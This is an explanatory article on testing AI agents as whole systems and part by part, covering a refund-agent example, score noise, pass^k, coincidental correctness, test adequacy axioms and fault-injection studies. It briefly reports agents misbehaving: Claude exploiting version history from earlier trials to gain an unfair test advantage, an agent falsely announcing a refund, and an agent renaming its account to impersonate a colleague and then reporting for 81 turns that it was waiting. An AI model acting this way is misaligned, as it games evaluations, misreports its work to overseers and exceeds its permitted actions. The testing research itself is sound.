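# Testing AI agents as whole systems and part by part: which failures each level misses

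## What an agent is made of and what a test can look at

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions with text, an agent can also search a database, edit a file or refund a customer, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Developers have to test an agent before release and after every change to the model, the instructions or the surrounding code. They can give the whole agent a task and grade the final state, or they can grade one part alone, such as the part that picks the next tool. An agent can pass either kind of test while failing the other.

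Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* reserves the term "agent" for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. It calls a system a workflow if a programmer has fixed the path in code. A tester knows in advance which steps a workflow should take, but often does not know this for an agent.

### The loop and its parts

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model first assembles a context, which is all the text the model will read: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's message and a record of earlier steps. The model reads the context and chooses a step. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function such as a database query. The software runs the function, adds the result to the context, updates the agent's memory if there is something to keep, and returns the context to the model. OpenAI's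 *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's programming agent, describes this cycle as the core of every agent. A turn ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle as memory, planning, tool use and observation, repeated until the agent has a solution.

The software around the model is the harness, or scaffold. It gives the model its context, runs its tool calls and stores its state. The planner decides which steps to take and in what order. Memory is whatever the agent keeps from earlier steps or sessions and brings back into the context, whether as a full record, a summary or notes that the harness searches.

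A component is a function of the agent whose input and output a tester can specify and check separately. In many agents, one model both plans and selects tools, and *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as selecting the right tools in the right order. A component may therefore not have its own code module, so it is unclear how far a tester can isolate it.

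### A refund agent at work

Consider an online shop with an agent that handles refunds. It has three tools, `look_up_order`, `check_policy` and `issue_refund`, and a memory of past conversations. A correct run might go like this:

1. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked and that she wants her money back. The harness searches the memory and finds a note that she sent a photograph of the crack two days ago. It puts the note and the message into the context.
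2. The model requests `look_up_order` for order 4471. The harness runs the function, which returns one kettle, $40, card payment, delivery nine days ago, no earlier refund.
3. The model requests `check_policy` for a damaged item nine days after delivery. The function returns the rule: a full refund within 30 days, if the shop has a photograph and the customer has confirmed the amount.
4. The model asks the customer to confirm a refund of $40 to her card, and she does.
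5. The model requests `issue_refund` for order 4471, $40, to the card. The payment system records the refund and returns a receipt number.
6. The model tells the customer that the money is on its way, and the harness saves a note of the refund in the memory.

Much of this run is ordinary code. The harness parses each tool call and checks that the agent has permission to make it, and the tools read and write the shop's records. These parts do the same thing every time they are given the same input and the same records. Choosing the next step, filling in the arguments of a tool call and writing to the customer all need a model call, which can give different results for the same input. Yang and colleagues describe memory managed by fixed rules, memory managed by a language model, and hybrids of the two.

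The same division appears in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for customer-service agents. Every tool in its simulated shop and airline is a Python function with a fixed effect on a database, while language models write both the agent's messages and the customer's. The business rules are partly in code and partly in prose. Code rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out from a written policy how many bags an airline passenger must pay for. A developer who moves a rule like that from prose into a tool can check it with an ordinary unit test, without calling a model.

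### What a test can grade

Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines terms for tests of this kind. A task is one test with defined inputs and success criteria. For example, the inputs could be the kettle complaint and a database that contains order 4471, and the criterion could be a single $40 refund. Each attempt at the task is a trial. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance, and code, a language model or a person can do the grading. The transcript, or trace, is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends.

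An end-to-end test grades only the outcome or the final answer. For the refund agent, the grader would check the payment records for exactly one refund of $40 to the customer's card. It would not rely on the agent's closing message, because an agent can announce a refund that never happened. OpenAI similarly notes that its programming agent's main output is often the code it changed on the user's machine, not the message that follows. Yao and colleagues compare the final database with the one correct state and check that the agent's replies contain the facts the customer asked for. They acknowledge that passing may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent might process a return without the confirmation that the policy requires.

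A trace check also runs the whole agent, but it grades the steps. On the kettle run, it could verify that `check_policy` came before `issue_refund`, that the customer agreed in between, and that the amount in the refund request matched the amount in the order. In Anthropic's experience, tests that demand a particular sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. The guide's advice is often to grade what the agent produced and not its path. That is a good argument against requiring `look_up_order` before `check_policy`, since reading the policy first would not be wrong. It is a much weaker argument against requiring the customer's consent before the payment, because the shop's policy requires that order.

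A component test gives one component a fixed input and grades that component's output. The tester could save the context as it stood after step 2, give it to the model and ask only for the next step. The test passes if the model requests `check_policy` with the right arguments. No money moves, and the test needs one model call instead of a whole conversation. A test of the memory could supply a fixed store of notes and the customer's message and check that the note about the photograph is retrieved. The tester can also test `check_policy` by passing in a delivery date 31 days old and expecting a refusal.

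Several graders can score the same run. The refund example in Anthropic's guide checks the final state of the ticket and the refund, looks for required tool calls (one with the amount capped at $100), limits the conversation to ten turns, and has a language model judge whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. A team that already runs end-to-end tests and saves the traces can add trace checks with little extra work beyond the grading, but it needs separate inputs for component tests.

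Graders and harnesses can also be at fault. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found ambiguous tasks, tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After the company fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because the company made several changes at once, the two scores alone don't show how much each change contributed.

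### The counterparts in ordinary software

Software engineers have long tested at several levels. In ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the foundation text of an international board that certifies testers, component (or unit) testing covers components in isolation, component integration testing covers the interfaces and interactions between them, and system testing covers the behaviour of the entire product, often on end-to-end tasks. The levels of agent testing correspond roughly to these, as follows.

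| Test of an agent | What it grades | On the kettle run | Nearest level in ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | One component's output for a fixed input | Does the model request `check_policy` after reading the order? | Component (unit) test |
| Trace check | The steps of a whole run | Did the customer agree before the refund? | Component integration test |
| End-to-end test | The outcome or final answer | Do the records hold one refund of $40? | System test |

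The match with ordinary software testing is loosest for trace checks, which correspond to integration tests. An integration test may join two components and replace the rest with stand-ins, whereas a trace check runs the whole agent and then examines how its parts worked together.

ISTQB's definition of regression testing also applies to agents unchanged. Regression testing confirms that a change has had no adverse consequences in the component that changed, in other components or in connected systems. For example, a new description for `check_policy` might leave that tool as accurate as before but still lead the model to call `issue_refund` too early.

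### Why runs vary

An ordinary unit test normally gives the same result each time it runs on unchanged code, but a test that involves a language model may not. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the software usually picks one at random using these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in principle the output should never vary.

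In practice it does, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the load on the server. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round at each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that batch size and the number and version of the graphics processors can all alter a model's responses significantly. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning. Testers cannot choose temperature 0 for those models because providers do not let users set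 the temperature, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

The loop magnifies small differences because whatever the model writes at one step becomes part of its input at the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this effect in programming agents. They ran three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, ten times each on the same 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and led to different solutions. Each configuration's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread. If a developer runs a test suite once before a change and once after it, a two-point drop in the score may be due to chance.

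An agent can reach the same result by different paths. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks, and measured the consistency of outcomes and of action sequences separately. Outcomes were only modestly consistent, even for the newest models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. This is another reason not to write trace checks that require one exact sequence.

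### Counting successes over several trials

Two measures describe success over repeated trials. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, which suits work where one good attempt is enough, such as searching for a program that passes its tests. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k trials succeed, for work where the agent must succeed every time. Suppose the refund agent handles the kettle task correctly in 75% of trials. Over three independent trials, pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%, while pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, so a shop that looked only at pass@3 would think the agent nearly perfect.

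The calculation assumes that no trial affects another. If the tester forgets to reset the database, the second trial finds order 4471 already refunded, and a correct agent should decline to pay. Data left over from earlier trials can also help an agent. Anthropic reports that in some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials.

It also applies to one task at a time. For a whole suite, pass^k is the average of the separate tasks' values, and raising the suite's average score to the power k usually gives a much lower number. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt on average. If every task had that same success rate, the agent would solve about 0.5% of tasks five times out of five (pass^5) and about 88% at least once in five attempts (pass@5). The measured figures were 15.5% and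 52.9%, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never, which can't be seen from the average score.

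## Theory: why neither level of testing can stand in for the other

An average score hides which tasks an agent fails, and it can also hide that one of the agent's parts has stopped working. Arithmetic, the theory of software testing and safety engineering give further reasons to test an agent both as a whole and part by part. Theory establishes only that each kind of test can miss failures the other would catch, and experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

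### How an average hides a broken part

Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on 500 tasks, of which 480 can be solved from the message and the order records alone and only 20 need the memory. A change to the memory search then cuts the number of the 20 memory tasks that the agent solves from 19 (95%) to 9 (45%). The overall score falls only from 86% to 84%, even though the agent now gets the wrong result for most customers who refer back to an earlier conversation.

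Whether the team would notice depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score. For a run of n tasks with a success rate of p, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 85% and 500 tasks, that is √(0.85 × 0.15/500), or 1.6 points. A comparison of two runs contains the chance errors of both, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the usual formula for independent runs:

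SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = √(1.6² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.3 points

By convention, testers treat a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 4.4 points here. With this suite, a team would detect a true 2-point drop about one time in seven. To detect it four times out of five, the team would need about 5,000 tasks in each run.

The team can do better without writing more tasks by comparing the two versions task by task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in noise. The tester subtracts the old score from the new one on each task and computes the standard error from those differences:

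SE(paired) = √((Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B))/n)

The covariance term is positive when both versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks, as they usually do, and it cancels the noise they share. If the ten broken memory tasks were the only results to change, the standard error would be 0.6 points, and the 2-point drop would be more than three times as large. In practice, other results flip as well. If 30 tasks went from pass to fail and 20 went the other way, the drop would still be 2 points, but the standard error would be 1.4, and the team again couldn't rule out chance. Averaging several runs of each task reduces these random flips. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test from two models to any number on the same questions.

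A suite can also contain less information than you would expect from its size. If 50 of its tasks are variations on the kettle complaint, they will tend to pass or fail together. For such groups, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds the covariance between tasks in the same group.

The damage to the memory is obvious when the tester scores the tasks that need it separately. On those 20 tasks, the score falls by 50 points, with a standard error of 12. But the tester has to know which tasks depend on the memory, and checking many groups of tasks produces false alarms. With 25 groups and the 1.96 threshold, about one group will appear to have changed by chance alone. A component test of the memory avoids the dilution because every input uses the memory.

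### Why the total does not locate the weak part

Suppose an agent issues a refund correctly only if its planner picks the right steps and its model then fills in the right arguments for each tool call. If these succeed independently with probabilities p and q, the agent succeeds with probability pq. An agent whose planner and arguments are each right 90% of the time succeeds 81% of the time, and so does an agent with an 81% planner and perfect arguments. Perfecting the arguments would raise the first agent to 90% but wouldn't improve the second. An end-to-end test measures only pq, so a developer also needs to test the planner or the arguments separately to tell which agent she has.

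Changes can also cancel out. If a new release raises the planner's success rate from 90% to 95% and lowers that of the arguments from 90% to 85.3%, the total stays at 81%. The overall score would not show the regression in the arguments, however many end-to-end tasks were run.

Component scores don't determine the whole agent's score either. If two parts each succeed on 90% of tasks and the agent needs both, it succeeds on 81% of tasks when their failures are independent, 90% when they fail on exactly the same tasks, and 80% when they never fail on the same task. The range of possible totals widens as the number of parts grows.

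The ambiguity appears in *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Postman, which makes tools for API developers. It gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked subtasks, such as renewing an expired login or repairing a rejected request, in simulated online services. Excluding two services with chains that no model passed, 219 of 855 runs on the longest chains failed. In 169 of those, the agent put the service into the correct final state and failed only because its answer had an error, such as a wrong value or a missing field. A pass/fail score gives such a run the same result as one in which the agent never logged in. Two of the remaining services accounted for 167 of the 169 runs.

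### Faults that never reach the outcome

A part can go wrong during a run and still leave the outcome correct. The software researcher Jeffrey Voas analysed this problem for ordinary programs with his PIE model, short for propagation, infection and execution. As *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains, a fault changes a program's output only if the program executes the faulty code, the code corrupts the program's state, and the corruption propagates to the output. If the corruption does not reach the output, the test passes anyway, which software engineers call coincidental correctness.

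The chance that a fault causes a wrong outcome is the product of three probabilities, each conditional on the one before. Suppose the refund agent's memory search has a fault that sometimes returns a note about a different customer. The agent searches the memory in 40% of tasks, the search returns a wrong note in 30% of those, and the wrong note changes the payment in 25% of the cases where it appears:

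0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.03

In a suite of 500 tasks, the search runs in 200, returns a wrong note in 60 of those, and causes a wrong payment in 15. The other 45 payments are still correct. The model might detect that the name on the note doesn't match the customer, or take the amount from the order records instead. A component test that inspects the notes directly would find the fault in 30% of its searches.

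The model's ability to recover from bad input helps customers but makes end-to-end tests less sensitive to faults. The agent's other failures reduce that sensitivity further. It already fails about 75 of its 500 tasks, so 15 more failures lower the pass rate by 3 points, which is again within the range of chance for two independent runs.

Defects hidden by coincidental correctness can also surface later, after an unrelated change to the code. Suppose the shop switches to a model that relies more on its notes, and the last probability rises from 25% to 75%. The fault now spoils 45 payments instead of 15. The developers will probably blame the new model, although the search was already faulty before the switch.

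*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) describes how to estimate the three probabilities. A tester can count how often the code runs, simulate faults to see how often they corrupt the state, and corrupt the state directly to see how often the output changes. Researchers have done much the same with agents, in fault-injection experiments that measure how much damage a final score can miss. Voas and a co-author later treated each location in a program as a place for an assertion, a small check on the internal state. A trace check on the retrieved notes works the same way. It can catch the wrong note in all 60 tasks, whether or not the note affects the payment, but it still misses faults in code that the run never reaches.

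### How much testing is enough

Voas's conditions concern one fault at a time. A broader question is whether tests that are sufficient for the whole agent are also sufficient for its parts, or the reverse. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, answered no to both for ordinary programs. She studied adequacy criteria, which are rules for deciding when a program has been tested enough, such as requiring every branch of the code to run at least once. She proposed eight axioms that any good criterion should satisfy, two of which deal with parts and wholes.

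The antidecomposition axiom holds that tests can be adequate for a program while the inputs they send to one of its components are inadequate for that component. Weyuker's example is a sorting routine inside a program that only ever passes it data already in order, so no test of the program makes the routine sort anything. In the refund agent, the model might decline every request for a refund on a purchase more than 30 days old without calling `check_policy`, so the tool never receives a date outside the limit. The tool could wrongly approve every late refund and the end-to-end tests would still pass, until a new model began calling the tool for those requests.

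The anticomposition axiom covers the opposite inference. Tests can be adequate for one program, and their outputs can be adequate tests for a second program, while the same tests are inadequate for the two programs joined. Suppose the refund agent's memory either holds a photograph or doesn't, and the payment goes either to a card or to a gift voucher. One task with a photograph and a card, and another with no photograph and a voucher, would cover both cases of each part. The two tasks would still miss a fault that appears only when there is no photograph and the payment goes to a card. If the agent had ten parts with two cases each, two tasks could still cover every case, but there would be 1,024 combinations.

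Weyuker argues that rejecting the axiom would mean accepting that testing can stop once the smallest modules have passed, without integration tests. Some common criteria do allow this. Weyuker notes that the axiom fails for statement coverage and branch coverage, which require only that each line or branch has run. A team that checks only whether its tests have called every tool and searched the memory is using the same kind of criterion.

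Her proof for mutation testing also connects the axiom to Voas's conditions. In mutation testing, a tester makes small deliberate changes to a program and requires at least one test to give a different output for each change. A set of tests may meet this requirement for the first program alone, but the second program may then turn the original and altered outputs into the same final result, in which case the tests no longer meet the requirement for the two programs run in sequence.

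Rosenblum (1997), in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*, accepts both axioms but considers them of limited use. They require only that some programs behave this way, so they describe the worst case rather than the usual one. They also assume that programs run one after another and that tests meet a criterion completely, which testers rarely achieve. These limits matter for agents, which call the same model repeatedly in a loop. The axioms rule out a general guarantee in either direction, but a developer can't use them to judge how much a particular component test is worth.

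Rosenblum's own definitions are closer to what a developer needs. He judges a component's tests by the inputs that a particular program sends to it. Adequate unit tests must cover every relevant class of those inputs, and adequate integration tests must make the program itself send them. A tester who writes a hundred tidy notes to test the refund agent's memory may meet an ordinary coverage rule but still miss the long, repetitive notes that the agent writes for itself. Saved traces can provide more realistic inputs.

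### Failure without a faulty part

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a system and not of its components. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but interactions between components can cause an accident even when every component is reliable. Making each component more reliable doesn't prevent this kind of accident.

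The refund agent could pay a customer twice even when each part works as designed. Its harness repeats any tool call that gets no reply within ten seconds, which is sensible on an unreliable network, and its payment tool carries out every valid request, as its specification requires. If the payment system records a $40 refund but takes twelve seconds to reply, the harness sends the request again and the customer receives $80. The harness passes its retry test and the tool passes its payment test. An end-to-end test with a fast payment system passes too, so testing the whole agent catches the failure only if the test environment includes the slow reply.

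*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, UndoBench, in which simple retries after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. It also describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for an answer. Wang and colleagues find no familiar model error in any single step and attribute the damage to how the steps connect. This is a less clear example than the double refund, because renaming an account was outside the agent's task and a trace check on permitted actions could have caught it. The long wait is harder to catch one step at a time, because each report was reasonable for an agent that believed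 it had asked the right person.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (August 2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified two conditions for a component's test results to remain valid for the assembled system. First, the component must behave in the system much as it did in its own tests, so that testers can bound any differences and trace them to the integration. Second, testers must be able to work out the behaviour of the whole system from the behaviour of its components and their specified interactions.

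Groups of agents weaken both conditions. In ordinary software, engineers fix the interface between two components in advance and can test against it, but the interface between two agents depends on what one writes during the run and how the other interprets it. The receiving agent may therefore get inputs unlike any in its component tests, and testers have no specification of the interactions to help them predict how the whole system will behave. Memory adds to the problem because an agent that has accumulated notes may behave differently from when it was tested.

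Richard and colleagues list four ways a system of agents can fail even though its components passed their tests. The table applies them to a shop that splits refund work among several agents with a shared memory.

| Pathway | What happens | Possible case in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence within the system | The assembly behaves in a way that testers cannot trace to one component | Refunds become more generous each week as the agents imitate one another's notes |
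| Joint inconsistency | Outputs that are valid separately contradict each other | One agent approves a refund on condition that the kettle comes back, and another tells the customer to keep it |
| Propagation | An error gains authority from each agent that relays it | One agent guesses that a photograph exists, the next records it as a fact, and a third pays |
| Configuration | The connections between components affect the result as strongly as the components do | The same agents pay too early because the policy check and the payment start together |

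The paper relies on a review of practices and on invented military scenarios, so it identifies gaps in the reasoning from tests to deployment but doesn't measure how often those gaps lead to failures. Experiments with simulated teams of agents have begun to measure such failures. The argument also applies more strongly to some parts of a single agent than to others. `look_up_order` has a fixed interface, so its component tests should still be a good guide to how it behaves inside the agent. The interface between the memory and the model is free text, so the two conditions are much less certain to hold there.

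Richard and colleagues do not think testing the assembled system is enough. They cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the variation between runs. The averaging problem also occurs at this level, and they conclude that testers have to measure this variation before claiming anything about how well components work together.

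### Multiplying the success rates of steps

Developers sometimes predict a whole agent's success rate by multiplying the success rates of its steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the run needs all of them, a six-step refund would succeed about 74% of the time (0.95⁶) and a 20-step task about 36% (0.95²⁰). An agent can therefore fail most of its long tasks even when its component scores look excellent.

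In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) considers the same model with time in place of steps. Task length is measured by how long a person would need. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. With steps, an agent that has a 95% chance of getting each one right has a half-life of about 13.5 steps. Ord does not claim that the failure rate is exactly constant, and suggests that departures from the curve could hint at what agents are doing wrong or right.

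Wang and colleagues give a more general formula, which doesn't assume a constant rate:

P(no failure in N steps) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

Here λₜ is the chance that the run fails at step t, given that it hasn't failed before. The 36% figure follows only if every λₜ is 5%. A component test estimates the chance of error in a context the tester chose, so the product is right only if the steps of a real run are as difficult as that context and every error is fatal.

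Agents can notice and repair many of their errors. If the refund agent requests order 4417 instead of 4471, the tool returns an order for a toaster and the agent can look again. Suppose the agent repairs four out of five errors without side effects. Only 1% of steps then do lasting harm, and the success rate over 20 steps is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. Wang and colleagues make a similar point with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. They assume that a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination at each step and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing for good. Raising the chance of recovery from 0 to 25% per step raises the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. They chose these numbers for illustration, but the calculation shows why a component test that counts first errors can badly underestimate an agent that recovers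 well.

Errors can also be correlated. Suppose 90% of customers have simple requests, on which the agent never errs, and 10% have difficult requests, on which it errs at half the steps. Its average success rate per step is 95%, but it still completes about 90% of its 20-step tasks because the errors are concentrated in a few runs. With no assumption about correlation, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time at each of 20 steps could complete anywhere from 0% to 95% of its tasks.

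An error early in a run can make later errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's history and found that its later accuracy fell. They also cite results for an early programming agent built on GPT-4, whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison of edits, because a difficult file could cause both the first failure and the later ones. This dependence reduces the chance of recovering after an error but doesn't change the chance of a run with no errors.

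Measurements differ on whether real agents do better or worse than the product of their subtask pass rates. In Wan and colleagues' benchmark they did much better. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the separate subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but it passed 72.7% of the chains. For all 19 models on nine of the simulated services, the prediction was 41% and the result was 74%. One explanation is that success is correlated, since a model that handles a service's early subtasks tends to handle the later ones. Another is that the grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier steps that later ones depend on. The median successful run used 14 tool calls for 20 nominal subtasks, so some of the gap comes from work that the agent could skip without failing.

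*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite for some models in a set of 23,392 runs. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, on tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22.2% of those. The paper attributes this to positive correlation between errors. Yet if the success rate of each stage stays the same, positive correlation raises the chance that all stages succeed. The later stages must therefore be harder than short tasks even when the earlier stages succeed, perhaps because the context is longer or because a small early mistake causes a failure later. The shortfall isn't universal. The ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, above the 34% that 0.763⁴ predicts, although a formula for one model need not hold for an average of ten.

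In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the accuracy of individual steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. These averages combine runs with and without earlier mistakes, so they don't show how much of the drop comes from harder steps and how much from earlier errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents in long tasks, concludes that the assumption that errors compound independently from step to step is a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. It finds that outcomes tend to be either fine or disastrous, and that researchers can't yet predict which runs will go wrong.

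It is still useful to compare the product of the steps' success rates with the measured total. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent that must make four independent repairs. If it succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it should complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A measured score of 10% would leave a large gap, which might come from earlier edits that damaged the code, a long record of tool calls that distracted the model, or a forgotten goal. The total doesn't show which, so the paper recommends measuring each stage under matching conditions and comparing an ordinary run with one in which the tester has repaired the state. For the refund agent, the tester could take failing runs, correct the retrieved note before the model reads it, and let the runs continue. If many more of them succeed, the damage came from the note. If not, the tester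 should look at the later steps.

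## Fault injection: breaking one part and watching the scores

In fault injection, the tester damages one part of a working agent, leaves the rest unchanged, reruns every test and records which scores fall. Because the tester knows the fault is present, any test whose score stays the same has missed it. This is the reverse of correcting a bad note partway through a failing run to see whether the note caused the failure.

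If the damaged part's own test fails while the end-to-end score barely changes, the end-to-end test has missed the fault. The tester also has to confirm that the damaged code ran, and needs a second run without the fault to see how much the scores vary by chance.

### A food-ordering agent divided into layers

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, used this design on a commercial agent that takes restaurant food and drink orders. They divided the agent into layers that roughly follow the path of a request. An early layer, the ontology, matches the customer's words to standard identifiers for menu items. Other layers detect what the customer wants, split the request into sub-goals, decide whether to escalate it, and check prices and allergens. The suite has 238 test cases in 23 groups, called slices, one for each function. For example, a case for the safety layer supplies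 a basket of items and checks the total price and the list of rejected products.

Before the experiment, the agent passed all 238 test cases, which consisted of 225 layer tests and 13 older end-to-end tests. The layer tests check what ordinary code computes from a fixed input and never call a language model, so they give the same result every time. Together they run in 2.39 seconds. Four slices, including those for memory and tool selection, had no cases, and the suite lists them as uncovered instead of counting them as passes.

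Zhang and colleagues then broke seven layers, one at a time, by replacing each layer's function with a degraded version. They did not change the safety and pricing code.

| Injected fault | Fall in the suite's average (points) | Fall in the layer's own slice (points) | Slices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic filter never rejects | 1.7 | 36.4 | 1 |
| Intent signals are empty | 4.2 | 25.0 | 2 |
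| Escalation never happens | 4.6 | 50.0 | 2 |
| Defence scan allows everything | 5.0 | 63.2 | 1 |
| Rewriting step leaves the text unchanged | 5.9 | 80.0 | 3 |
| Decomposer finds no sub-goals | 5.9 | 90.9 | 2 |
| Ontology finds no menu items | 26.5 | 95.2 | 9 |

With the off-topic filter disabled, four cases failed, which is 36% of the filter's 11 cases but only 1.7% of the suite. Across the first six faults, which had mostly local effects, the suite average fell by 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the score on the matching slice of cases fell by 25 to 91 points.

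To measure how well the slices locate a fault, Zhang and colleagues ranked the 19 slices that had cases by how far their scores fell. The damaged layer's slice fell furthest in five of the seven experiments and was among the three worst in all seven. In the other two, a small slice that depends on the damaged layer fell further. Without intent signals, for instance, five of the six cases on answering common questions failed.

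Breaking the ontology lowered scores in the most slices because later layers need the identifiers it supplies. The allergen slice fell to zero even though the allergen code was unchanged, so a developer who looked only at the worst slice would start in the wrong place. The drop in nine slices at once is a better clue because it suggests a fault in something they share.

The main suite uses the menu of a kopitiam, a Southeast Asian coffee shop. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the menu of Starbucks in Singapore and 16 new cases. All seven matching slices fell by 50 to 100 points. These falls were certain, because the researchers had already checked that the new tests failed under the matching faults. The new evidence is that no other slice moved in six of the experiments. The ontology fault again affected other slices. The masking seen in the main suite did not recur. The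 average fell by 6 to 38 points, because each case counts for about 6 points in a suite of 16, compared with 0.4 in a suite of 238.

### How far the ordering study goes

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of their main result follows from the test design. They wrote each slice to check one layer, so it should fail when that layer breaks. They give more weight to the small changes in the average score and in the scores on the other slices.

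But the average changed little mostly because it combines the broken part's score with the scores for the other parts. The study's "aggregate" is the average of the component suite, not the share of customers who received the right order. The result shows dilution, as in the earlier example where only 20 of 500 refund tasks needed the memory, but it doesn't show how many complete orders the damaged agent would have got right. An agent without an off-topic filter might still take every ordinary order correctly, while an agent that recognises nothing on the menu might take none.

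These drops would also be easy to notice in the current suite. The tests are deterministic and the agent had passed all of them, so even four failures definitely show that something changed. The drops would be much harder to detect in a noisy suite of the same size. With 238 end-to-end tasks and a success rate of 85%, two independent runs would have to differ by about 6.4 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. None of the six local faults lowered the average by that much.

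The choice of faults also favours the slices, because each injected fault disables a layer's function outright, whereas a real regression may affect only some inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore restored two real faults that they had fixed in the past, and neither changed any slice's score. One made the off-topic filter reject legitimate questions about what the agent could do. The other left the agent unable to tell which item a customer had picked from an earlier list.

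The first of these is particularly informative because the filter did have tests. Four of its 11 test cases had failed when the filter rejected nothing, but none of the 11 contained the kind of question that it had wrongly rejected in use. For some other past faults, the developers had written the test together with the repair, so replaying those faults would have shown little. A fairer trial needs faults discovered after the tests are finalized, and Zhang and colleagues don't yet have such a collection.

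An early version of the experiment also produced a false result. The researchers had reused one running copy of the agent, so orders from one round stayed on record in the next. Tests that list a customer's orders then failed under every fault, which made listing orders appear to depend on every layer. The researchers found the mistake when they ran the suite twice with no fault and some scores differed between the runs. They now build a fresh copy of the agent for each round.

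### Changing a whole agent at random

Mutation testing of the whole agent can detect changes in the model's choices that tests without model calls miss, but its results vary from run to run. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes 12 kinds of deliberate change, or mutation. Four alter the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym or deleting an instruction. Three alter the tools by removing one, reordering them or making a tool's description misleading. Two replace the model with one of similar ability or a weaker one. The last three alter the context by shortening it, adding irrelevant passages or changing its order.

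A changed output is enough evidence for ordinary programs, but an agent's output varies even without a mutation. Bhardwaj therefore requires the mutation to flip the verdict on a task, change the pass rate by more than chance would explain, or shift the distribution of outputs or trace features. A good agent should also tolerate some mutations, such as replacing "summarize" with "condense", though deleting an instruction should usually matter.

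Repeating each task many times is expensive, so AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed. Testing stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a pass rate of 90% is acceptable and 80% would be a regression. After each trial, the tester adds the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at 80% than at 90%:

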